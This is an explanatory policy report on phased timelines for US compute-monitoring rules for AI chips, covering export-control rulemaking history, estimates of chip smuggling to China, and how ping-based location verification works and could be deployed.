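# Phased timelines for mandatory compute-monitoring rules: interim rules, pilots in partner countries and compliance deadlines

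## What compute-monitoring rules require and what a phased timeline contains

A compute-monitoring rule is a legal duty to report or prove where advanced AI chips are, who uses them or how much computing they do. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The duty can apply to chip makers, exporters, data centres or cloud firms. A government can impose it all at once or in stages, and a phased timeline sets the dates for each stage.

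### Why governments want to monitor chips

Most of the pressure for such rules comes from US export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces those controls, began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. BIS (2022) explained in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that it did so because such chips can contribute to weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses.

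A licence governs a sale, but chips often change hands several times. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale creates an opportunity for diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. The researcher Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that, in the usual scheme, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace other likely routes, including purchases by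 universities.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

To look for diversion, BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, firms' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Its budget is small and its technology is outdated, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026). As a result, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

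The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, illustrates that gap. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. It is unclear whether the other 50,000 are in China. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

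### How many chips, and how anyone knows

Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name its source. The most likely source is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its median estimate for the two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The same work also gives a figure of 452,000, which is easy to confuse with the median. That figure combines two earlier estimates by other analysts and is in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power relative to one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI's own median in that unit is about 660,000.

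Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results, giving more weight to the first. For the first estimate, its researchers added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 chips, and reduced that total to account for allegations that might prove false. They then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. Their central guess was that a quarter of smuggling is discovered, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by what each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips) and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gave 700,000.

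The rough agreement between the export-end count and the dealer-end model offers limited reassurance. More than four-fifths of the chips in the export-end count come from two allegations that have not been through a trial, one involving Megaspeed and the other a criminal case in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The dealer-end model takes much of its design from CNAS (2025), an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That study put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips and described some of its own market data as patchy and likely unreliable.

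Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap would equal about 100,000 chips. This is good evidence of large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but it doesn't make the total number of smuggled chips any less uncertain. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than several hundred thousand, give or take a factor of two.

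### The four things a rule can monitor

A rule can require monitoring of a chip's location, its end user, large clusters and training runs, or rented cloud access. How soon a requirement can take effect depends largely on which firms hold the information, and these differ in each case.

Location verification is any method of checking where a chip is after export. The data-centre operator has this information, but the exporter knows only where it sent the chip. In-person inspections require little more than access to the building and a list of serial numbers, but they are slow and expensive. A video tour costs less but is easier to fake. Ping-based location verification times a signed reply from the chip to a trusted server to calculate the chip's maximum distance from that server. It requires suitable firmware on the chip and a set of these "landmark" servers at known places.

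Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed five kinds of method for whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Avellar notes, however, that the ping provides little information while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that early versions also locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, which is a problem for a data centre near a border.

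Checking the end user requires paperwork but no new hardware. The seller can compare the order and the buyer's declarations with company registers and BIS's Entity List of restricted organisations. Banks call the same exercise "know your customer". Avellar finds it effective at exposing hidden owners before a sale but unsuitable for monitoring what happens afterwards. To cover that period, a rule must also impose a duty on later sales. BIS did this in January 2026 when it opened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under licences that require sellers to identify and document downstream users.

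A cluster is a large group of chips wired together to work as one machine, and a training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The developer and the data-centre operator hold the facts about both, and the simplest way to collect them is a periodic form. BIS proposed one in September 2024. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, US companies and others who develop advanced models or possess large clusters would have reported every quarter. The proposal rested mainly on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and on the Defense Production Act. Such forms are easy to collect but hard to check, because an outsider needs detailed data from inside a cluster to know what it is computing. The industry and policy experts that Tang and Tran convened were warier of this kind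 of monitoring than of location checks, chiefly for privacy reasons.

The first two checks do not detect rented access. A Chinese company can lease time on chips in a Malaysian data centre while every chip stays at its licensed location with the approved buyer. The smuggling estimates exclude this computing, much of which has been legal, though BIS brought part of it under licence in November 2026. Cloud providers already meter each customer's use for billing, so a rule must add proof of identity and a threshold above which the provider reports. Tang and Tran's experts reasoned that if a customer can evade the threshold by splitting one large job across ten clusters, the threshold may have to be ten times lower, and providers may have to compare behaviour across accounts. University researchers and start-ups would then face extra scrutiny too.

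### The parts of a phased timeline

Northmoor, a hypothetical exporter, builds servers in Texas and sells them to data centres in Malaysia. It has 10,000 AI chips abroad and ships another 1,000 each month. On 1 January of the first year, Congress enacts a law, also hypothetical, that directs BIS to require location verification for exported AI chips. This creates a duty for BIS but not yet for Northmoor, whose lawyers start studying the law.

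In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before BIS has considered firms' comments and which BIS may revise afterwards. If BIS had issued a proposed rule instead, firms could have commented on the draft, and nothing would have bound them until a final version appeared. The chip controls also began as an interim final rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

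The rule's effective date, the day it becomes law, is 1 September. From that day Northmoor must keep a register of serial numbers and buyers. Its duty to verify locations has a later compliance date, the day from which a given party must meet a given duty. In real rules, the gap between the two dates can be weeks or years. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, one set of chip rules took effect on 2 December 2024, appeared in the Federal Register on 5 December and set a compliance date of 31 December for certain items.

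Over the autumn and winter, Northmoor joins a pilot, a limited trial of the method with stated measures of success. Malaysia agrees to host it and so becomes a partner country. The trial covers 500 chips, and BIS has said in advance that 98 percent must respond each day. The trial misses this target because the system reports chips as missing whenever engineers switch off a row of servers for maintenance. BIS amends the rule to allow chips to go 72 hours without responding.

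The staggered compliance dates come next. Large exporters such as Northmoor must verify new shipments from 1 March of the second year, and small ones from 1 September. Chips already sold and running are called the installed base, and Northmoor's has grown to 24,000 by March. BIS gives owners another year to update the chips that can take new firmware and permanently exempts the rest. Temporary and permanent exemptions like these are called grandfathering.

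For the first six months after its compliance date, Northmoor also benefits from enforcement discretion. BIS has announced that it will not penalise late or incomplete reports during this period, though it can still penalise sales to forbidden buyers. Because this discretion does not change the law, it can cause trouble if it lasts. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from that January, but it did not formally rescind most of the text until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the uncertainty between those dates about which parts still applied.

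Full enforcement begins for Northmoor on 1 September of the second year, when a missing report can bring a fine. A year later, BIS reviews how many alerts uncovered real diversion and what the reports cost, then decides whether to keep, change or end the duty.

### Too early or too late

Northmoor shipped 14,000 chips between enactment and its first compliance date, and nobody had to verify where they went. An earlier date would have covered more of them, but the duty would have taken effect before anyone had noticed the maintenance problem, and BIS would have spent its first months looking for servers that were only switched off. Every phased timeline must weigh the risk of relying on untested methods against a longer period without monitoring.

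The argument over the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks on exported AI chips, is similar. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has since said that staff from Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and his admission that they never put it in writing. His account is weak evidence by itself, but Huang's testimony describes Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia has already deployed to help detect smuggling, so "untested" now looks too strong, at least for the chips the tool covers.

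Others find the bill too slow. Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 text allows a full year before chips must carry a security mechanism. Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how many chips could be smuggled during such a wait. Its median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, or about 23,000 a month, with an interval of 9,000 to 63,000 a month. Monitoring would have caught only some of these, and smuggling may since have fallen because investigators have broken up several large rings.

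The harm from a premature rule is harder to measure. False alarms take time from an agency with few investigators, and firms may pay for equipment that a revised rule makes useless. Foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips may look for other suppliers. But most of these problems come from the newer technical methods. A register of serial numbers or a check on a buyer's owners relies on records firms can already obtain, so BIS could require either on the effective date while a pilot is still testing the ping.

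## Choosing between an interim rule and a proposed rule

A government writing a chip-monitoring rule has to decide whether firms may comment before the rule binds them or only afterwards. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually makes this decision, and export-control law gives it more discretion than most agencies have.

### How the two routes work

Most US regulations follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency writes a draft and, if the rule is important, sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. The agency then publishes the draft in the Federal Register as a proposed rule and invites comments, often for 30 or 60 days. Staff read the comments, answer the significant ones in writing and revise the text. The final rule goes back to OIRA, appears in the Federal Register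 and normally takes effect at least 30 days later. A firm that still objects can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored serious evidence or adopted something that nobody could have foreseen from the draft.

An interim final rule binds firms while they are still writing comments, and the agency usually has no deadline for revising it. Most agencies need a good reason to skip the proposed rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites the American Action Forum, a nonprofit, as saying that agencies often reserve interim rules for "emergencies and other times of need".

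BIS can issue an interim rule without an emergency. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its export rules from the duties to publish a proposal, take comments and delay the effective date, as BIS explained in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The section also exempts these rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A firm can still argue in court that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't bring the usual claim that the agency weighed the evidence badly.

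The practical case for the exemption is that a proposed rule gives buyers advance warning. They can stock up on a chip before it requires a licence, and if BIS proposes to monitor newly exported chips, smugglers can buy unmonitored ones first. But an interim rule with a distant compliance date gives the same warning, so BIS gains surprise only if the duty begins soon after publication.

The exemption covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS could therefore use it to require location checks on American chips in a Malaysian data centre, but it applies much less clearly to a duty on a Texas data centre that exports nothing. The exemption also does not excuse BIS from the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes that law's procedure in *Applicability of the Congressional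 Review Act* (2026). An agency must send each new rule to both houses before the rule takes effect, and Congress has 60 days to use a special procedure to cancel it.

### What each route costs

An interim rule removes only the wait between a finished draft and a binding duty, though for a complicated rule that wait can easily last a year. BIS must still draft the text and consult other departments, and OIRA may still review it. These steps can be slow. The Commerce Department promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. BIS sent a final rule to OIRA on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), and firms waited until November for a new text.

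For most agencies, notice and comment makes a rule somewhat harder to repeal, because a later government has to repeat the procedure and explain why it now reads the evidence differently. BIS rules lack this protection. The exemption in section 1762 covers suspensions and repeals as well as new controls, so BIS can undo an export rule immediately, however carefully an earlier government consulted on it. A full comment period might win a monitoring rule some support in industry or abroad, but it would give the rule little legal protection.

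Comments on a proposed rule are predictions, and regulators have to guess how far firms exaggerate their costs. Comments on an interim rule should be more useful because they can draw on experience, provided that the rule lasts long enough for firms to gain some and the agency considers the comments. The Affiliates Rule, a 2025 rule about hidden ownership, met neither condition. BIS suspended it after six weeks. When BIS extended the suspension a year later, it acknowledged that it had not considered the comments and left them for future rulemakings.

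### The US record since 2022

BIS and the White House have tried both routes. The last column gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Published | Effective | Compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls (interim final rule) | 13 October 2022 | 7, 12 and 21 October 2022 | Same days, with a temporary licence for some manufacturing | In force, with revisions |
| Executive order with interim reporting thresholds | 1 November 2023 | 30 October 2023 | Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
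| AI reporting rule (proposed rule) | 11 September 2024 | None | None | Never became final |
| AI Diffusion Rule (interim final rule) | 15 January 2025 | 13 January 2025 | 15 May 2025, and 15 January 2026 for some provisions | Never enforced; mostly rescinded 19 November 2026 |
| Affiliates Rule (interim final rule) | 30 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | Same day, with a temporary licence for some transactions | Suspended from 10 November 2025 to 10 January 2027 |
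| Remote-access rule (interim final rule) | 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Same day, with 90 days for some existing services | In force; comments close 19 January 2027 |

### The October 2022 controls

BIS released the chip controls on Friday 7 October 2022, and they took effect in three stages. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), restrictions on chipmaking items began that same day, restrictions on Americans who support certain Chinese chip plants on 12 October, and controls on advanced chips and supercomputers on 21 October. The official text appeared in the Federal Register on 13 October, the day scheduled for BIS's public briefing, when two of the three stages had already begun. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff wrote in *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) that they expected "total chaos for a while".

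BIS issued a temporary general licence, which companies could use without applying if they met its terms. It let them continue certain manufacturing in China until April 2023 if the products were destined for other countries. BIS (2022) said the aim was to minimise the short-term impact on the semiconductor supply chain. Such a licence is useful in a phased rule because the main duty can start on the first day while the part that would stop factories is delayed.

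The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the comment deadline from 12 December 2022 to 31 January 2023, partly so that firms could draw on its briefings in their comments. In October 2023 it published a revised interim final rule, which took effect on 17 November. The revision kept the China-wide licensing requirements and closed loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. One commercially important loophole had let Nvidia design two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed just under the 2022 limits. Nvidia sold them for about a year before the revision covered both.

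The controls have since stayed in place through two changes in how the government uses them. In January 2026 the Trump administration opened a path for H200 sales to China through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which only eased the review of licence applications. In November the administration tightened controls on chips in third countries. Exporters needed a licence throughout. A licensing rule probably lasts longer because a government that wants more trade can approve more applications without changing the rule.

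If a new government dislikes a reporting duty, officials can narrow the form or stop collecting it, but they can't relax the duty by granting approvals. This makes the next case more worrying for compute monitoring than its limited legal effect suggests.

### The reporting rule that never took effect

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, contained the first US reporting thresholds for computing power. The order instructed the Commerce Department to begin requiring reports within 90 days. Interim thresholds applied until Commerce set its own technical conditions. A developer would report a model that used more than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The owner of a computing cluster would report it if the machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and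 could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second.

That last figure is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s at the 16-bit precision common in training. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the other general threshold, 10^26 operations, in 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training runs take several times longer because chips never work at full speed.

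BIS ran a pilot survey of companies in 2024 and then published a proposed rule on 11 September, with comments due on 11 October. It had reason to take this slower route. Most of the firms concerned were American companies operating in the United States, so the exemption from public comment for export rules did not fit. BIS relied instead on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industry for defence purposes but generally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a new regulation. The proposal kept the 10^26 training threshold and raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second.

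Of the six attempts, this one had the most careful rulemaking process. BIS had provisional numbers, a trial of the questions and a comment period before anyone faced a permanent duty. But the process was too slow. BIS published the proposal more than ten months after the executive order and had not finished the final version when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no final rule followed.

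An interim rule would have started the reports sooner, and the government might have had two or three quarters of data by the time the new administration revoked the order. But the reporting requirement would probably still have ended, because the new administration objected to the whole order and could have dropped a binding rule as easily as an unfinished one. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a government that wanted the reports could have continued to require them without the order.

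### The AI Diffusion Rule

Five days before leaving office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It extended licence requirements for advanced chips to the whole world and, for the first time, required licences for the weights of the most advanced AI models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). BIS gave firms 120 days to comply with most of the rule and 365 days for three paragraphs of one supplement. A rule this complicated needed a delay of that kind, but the delay also put the main compliance date almost four months into the next presidency, when officials who had not written the rule could drop it before any firm had to comply.

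The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) filed its comments on 15 April, three months after the rule took effect and one month before firms had to comply. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Commerce issued two versions of the release, writing in one that it had "announced" the rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" it. It later told GAO that it had only begun the process, and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking removed it.

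According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was a "rule" that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce replied that the release only told the public how it intended to use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in May 2026 because the instruction applied to every firm under the rule, no further step was pending that might change it, and in practice it suspended licensing and reporting duties that were still law. The Congressional Record (2026) published the decision on 18 May, which by Senate practice opens the period for a vote to disapprove. However, GAO cannot order an agency to enforce anything, and firms still had to judge how much risk to take.

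One of the precedents in GAO's decision bears directly on monitoring. In January 2026, GAO held that a press statement by the regulator of US credit unions was also a rule. The statement told some credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. If BIS dropped a chip-reporting duty by press release, Congress would therefore have a good argument that it was entitled to a vote.

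The confusion spread to an older control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the company's data centre was in, for example, Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to another part of the export regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had disappeared with it. BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release, that the requirement still applied in full (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). The doubt concerned Chinese-owned companies in third countries, where the risk of diversion is high.

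BIS could have avoided most of this by publishing a short rule in May 2025 that suspended the new text and restored the old. Section 1762 allowed it to do so without notice, and six months later it used the same power to suspend the Affiliates Rule.

### The Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, a company on BIS's Entity List could often buy American goods through a subsidiary that the list did not name. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or in combination. It resembled a duty to monitor end users, because exporters had to find out who owned their customers in order to comply.

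The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, the day BIS released it. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) notes that a temporary general licence allowed some transactions the rule would otherwise have restricted. But the licence was narrow, and Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* describes the difficulty for businesses without ready access to ownership data. Banks had this data because the Treasury has applied a similar 50 percent test to financial sanctions for years, but many exporters lacked it. A month's delay would have let exporters buy the same databases.

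Six weeks after the rule began, the government suspended it as part of a trade agreement with China. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) points out that the suspension applied to every country. The check on hidden owners therefore also lapsed for companies with no connection to China. BIS made the change properly, in a final rule called *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). A stay like this one leaves a rule's text in place but suspends its legal effect until a stated date, so exporters knew which duties applied and when the suspended ones would return.

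The stay was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS filed an extension on 5 November and published it on the 9th, which moved the end to 10 January 2027. The rule returns then unless BIS acts again. Exporters therefore have to keep their screening staff during the two-month extension, even though there is little for them to do.

### The remote-access rule

The newest interim rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published. In a press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS did not write it alone and may not have written it at all.

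Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Sales to American-headquartered companies in those five countries are exempt, but exporters must file reports on them.

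The rule gives data centres that were already providing significant computing to the restricted companies before publication 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those without one by 17 February 2027 "face future export restrictions". Press accounts of this deadline are misleading. Johnson reported that it applies to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. For sales, Morrison Foerster identify a separate 30-day provision, which is conditional and covers only qualifying shipments that were already on their way. Neither provision helps a firm that had signed a contract by 19 November but not yet shipped. An exporter that relied on the press version and sent chips to a Malaysian buyer in December could break the law.

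The timetable is tight for the data centres too. They must obtain a licence within 90 days, not just apply for one, so their compliance depends partly on how fast BIS works. Comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days to change the rule before the deadline. Morrison Foerster expect the main subjects of those comments to include the 12 million threshold and the method for adding up capacity across linked data centres. A company with computing capacity near the threshold may have to apply for a licence, or move customers between sites, because of a figure that BIS later revises.

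This rule also carries more legal risk than the others. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), finds that the new rule narrows this position considerably without abandoning it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier data-centre deployments "contestable". Section 1762 protects BIS from the complaint that it did not consult, but a data centre could still argue that renting out computing is not an export. BIS appears to have anticipated this argument by attaching the duty to the chips, including a change in their use after export, and by making the penalty for missing the 90 days a restriction on future shipments.

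### Which rules lasted

Of the four interim rules in the table, only the October 2022 controls have both lasted and operated for long. The remote-access rule is too new to judge. Interim rules can still be worthwhile for an outgoing government. The AI Diffusion Rule did not last, but another interim rule from the same week is still in use. On 16 January 2025 BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required chip factories and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the export controls unless specified evidence shows otherwise. The Trump administration kept it. In April 2026 BIS (2026) gave chip designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status under the rule, and in November BIS reduced the ways to overcome the presumption.

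The same outgoing administration issued both January 2025 rules using the same legal device, but their politics differed. The AI Diffusion Rule placed new burdens on allies and on most foreign buyers of American chips, and according to Morrison Foerster, industry and partner governments protested. The foundry rule affected fewer firms, and both administrations shared its aim of stopping Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through intermediaries. Two rules are a small sample, and BIS has had other reasons for what it kept. Still, the comparison suggests that a monitoring rule is more likely to survive an election if it concentrates on diversion to China and places few burdens on allies who are not suspected of it.

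A focus on evasion offers less protection in a trade negotiation, and may even be a liability. The Affiliates Rule was aimed at evasion, and the administration that wrote it suspended it within six weeks because the suspension was worth something to China. Location verification could become a bargaining chip in the same way. BIS could not prevent this by issuing a proposed rule first, but Congress could make it harder by writing the duty and its deadlines into a statute, as the Chip Security Act would.

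### What early preparation was worth

A firm that prepares early for a rule spends money to comply with a text that may change. If the text does change, the amount the firm loses depends largely on what it bought.

Work tailored closely to a rule's wording has fared worst. Nvidia earned about a year of Chinese sales from the A800 and H800, then had to redesign again. Some exporters planned around the AI Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions or classified model weights under its new category, but BIS deleted most of those provisions in November 2026 without having enforced them. Competitors that waited until May 2025 avoided the expense. In October 2022, however, no one could wait, because the first duties began on the day of release.

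Information about customers has kept its value much better. Goodwin (2025) presented the stay of the Affiliates Rule as extra time to study ownership and supply chains before the rule came back. A year later, a firm that took this advice did not have to comply with the Affiliates Rule, but it did have to comply with the remote-access rule, which requires exporters and data centres to look for direct or indirect ownership by parties in embargoed countries. The Affiliates Rule test is based on shares held by listed parties and the remote-access test on a parent company's location, but much of the underlying research is the same. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* gave similarly general advice after the 2025 withdrawal, to prepare for new controls. It listed controls aimed at Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots as one possibility, and four of the five newly licensed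 countries are in Southeast Asia.

Data centre operators that did not expect a rule may be the worst-placed firms in late 2026. Some built their business on BIS's published view that cloud access was not an export, and they now have until February to obtain licences for services that were lawful when they began. A proposed rule would have given them time to renegotiate contracts, but it would also have given their restricted customers time to finish a training run.

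This record supports splitting a compute-monitoring rule between the two routes. An interim rule suits serial-number registers and ownership checks, since a firm will probably need those records under any later rule and loses little if BIS revises the details. A technical standard for ping-based location verification would be riskier to issue as an interim rule, because chip designers would commit engineering time and perhaps hardware to it, and a revision a year later could waste both. BIS would do better to propose that standard first and use the comment period to test it.

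## Estimating how long the monitoring technology takes to deploy

Published estimates of the time needed to add location checks to AI chips range from six months to several years. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about whom the checks must stop. Catching a reseller who relabels boxes in Malaysia takes far less engineering than catching a government with its own chip laboratories. Most of the debate is about ping-based location verification, so a timetable has to start with what that method requires.

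### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Recent AI chips ship with a secret key, a long number that is unique to each chip and should never leave the hardware. The chip can use this key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. This feature, called attestation, already has commercial uses.

A location check also measures how long the chip takes to reply. A landmark server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts timing. The chip signs the number and returns it. The server stops timing when the reply arrives, then checks the signature. A smuggler can't replay an old reply, because the number changes every time, and can't have a different chip near the server answer, because that chip has a different key.

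Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways. The reply time therefore sets a limit:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows 5 in each direction, which puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server.

The true distance is usually much shorter than this limit, because cables take detours, routers hold traffic in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. The server can't distinguish these delays from distance. If the signature takes 5 milliseconds, it adds 500 km to the limit, so as far as the server can determine, a chip in the next street could be in another country. The server can narrow the range by repeating the ping and keeping the fastest reply. Adding a second landmark also narrows it, because the chip must be within range of both.

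These delays only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method can show that a chip is near an approved site but not that it has left. A chip 3,000 km away needs at least 30 milliseconds to reply over fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out that distance. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds is weaker evidence, because the chip could be 3,000 km away or nearby on a busy network.

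Whether 1,000 km is good enough depends on how far the server is from China. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need the reply in less than 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. That realistically means placing the server in the same city as the chips, or even the same building.

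*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the precision of ping-based location as about 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is precise to 3 to 100 metres, and methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi routers are precise to 50 to 500 metres in most cities. But people have long faked both, and GPS signals may not reach inside a data centre. Pings are harder to fake, though IAPS warns that private fibre lines can carry signals faster than a verifier expects. This matters most if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet delays, which is more precise but less secure than using the physical limit on signal speed.

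The same report separates finding a chip that could be anywhere from the easier problem of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. Finding a chip anywhere still has unresolved technical issues, while a solution to the easier problem is "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible". An export rule mostly needs the easier one. Honest owners might welcome it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable location reports could reduce their compliance work by giving them evidence that they have not diverted any chips.

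A ping also needs a live connection, so it can't check chips in an "air-gapped" data centre, which has no link to outside networks, any more than it can check chips stored in a warehouse. A smuggler who can't fake a fast reply can leave the chip offline. Investigators may therefore learn most from chips that stop answering or whose usual reply time suddenly changes. Ordinary network changes can have the same effects, and only a pilot can measure how often they do.

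### The tasks and their order

The chip designer's main job is the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic functions. Its engineers have to write code for the signed exchange and isolate that code from the rest of the chip. Avellar puts the development cost at under $1 million. The designer also has to record which public key belongs to which chip and protect those records from tampering. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. This saves a lot of time, because it is hard to give a chip a well-protected secret after it has left the factory.

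Somebody also has to set up the landmark servers. IAPS estimates that the network would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the network checked a million exported chips, that would be $2.50 to $12.50 a year per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Renting existing machines might be quicker than installing new ones, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's cloud servers as landmarks. Deciding where to put the servers is harder. IAPS calls their placement "not a trivial issue" and expects operators to revise it as internet traffic changes.

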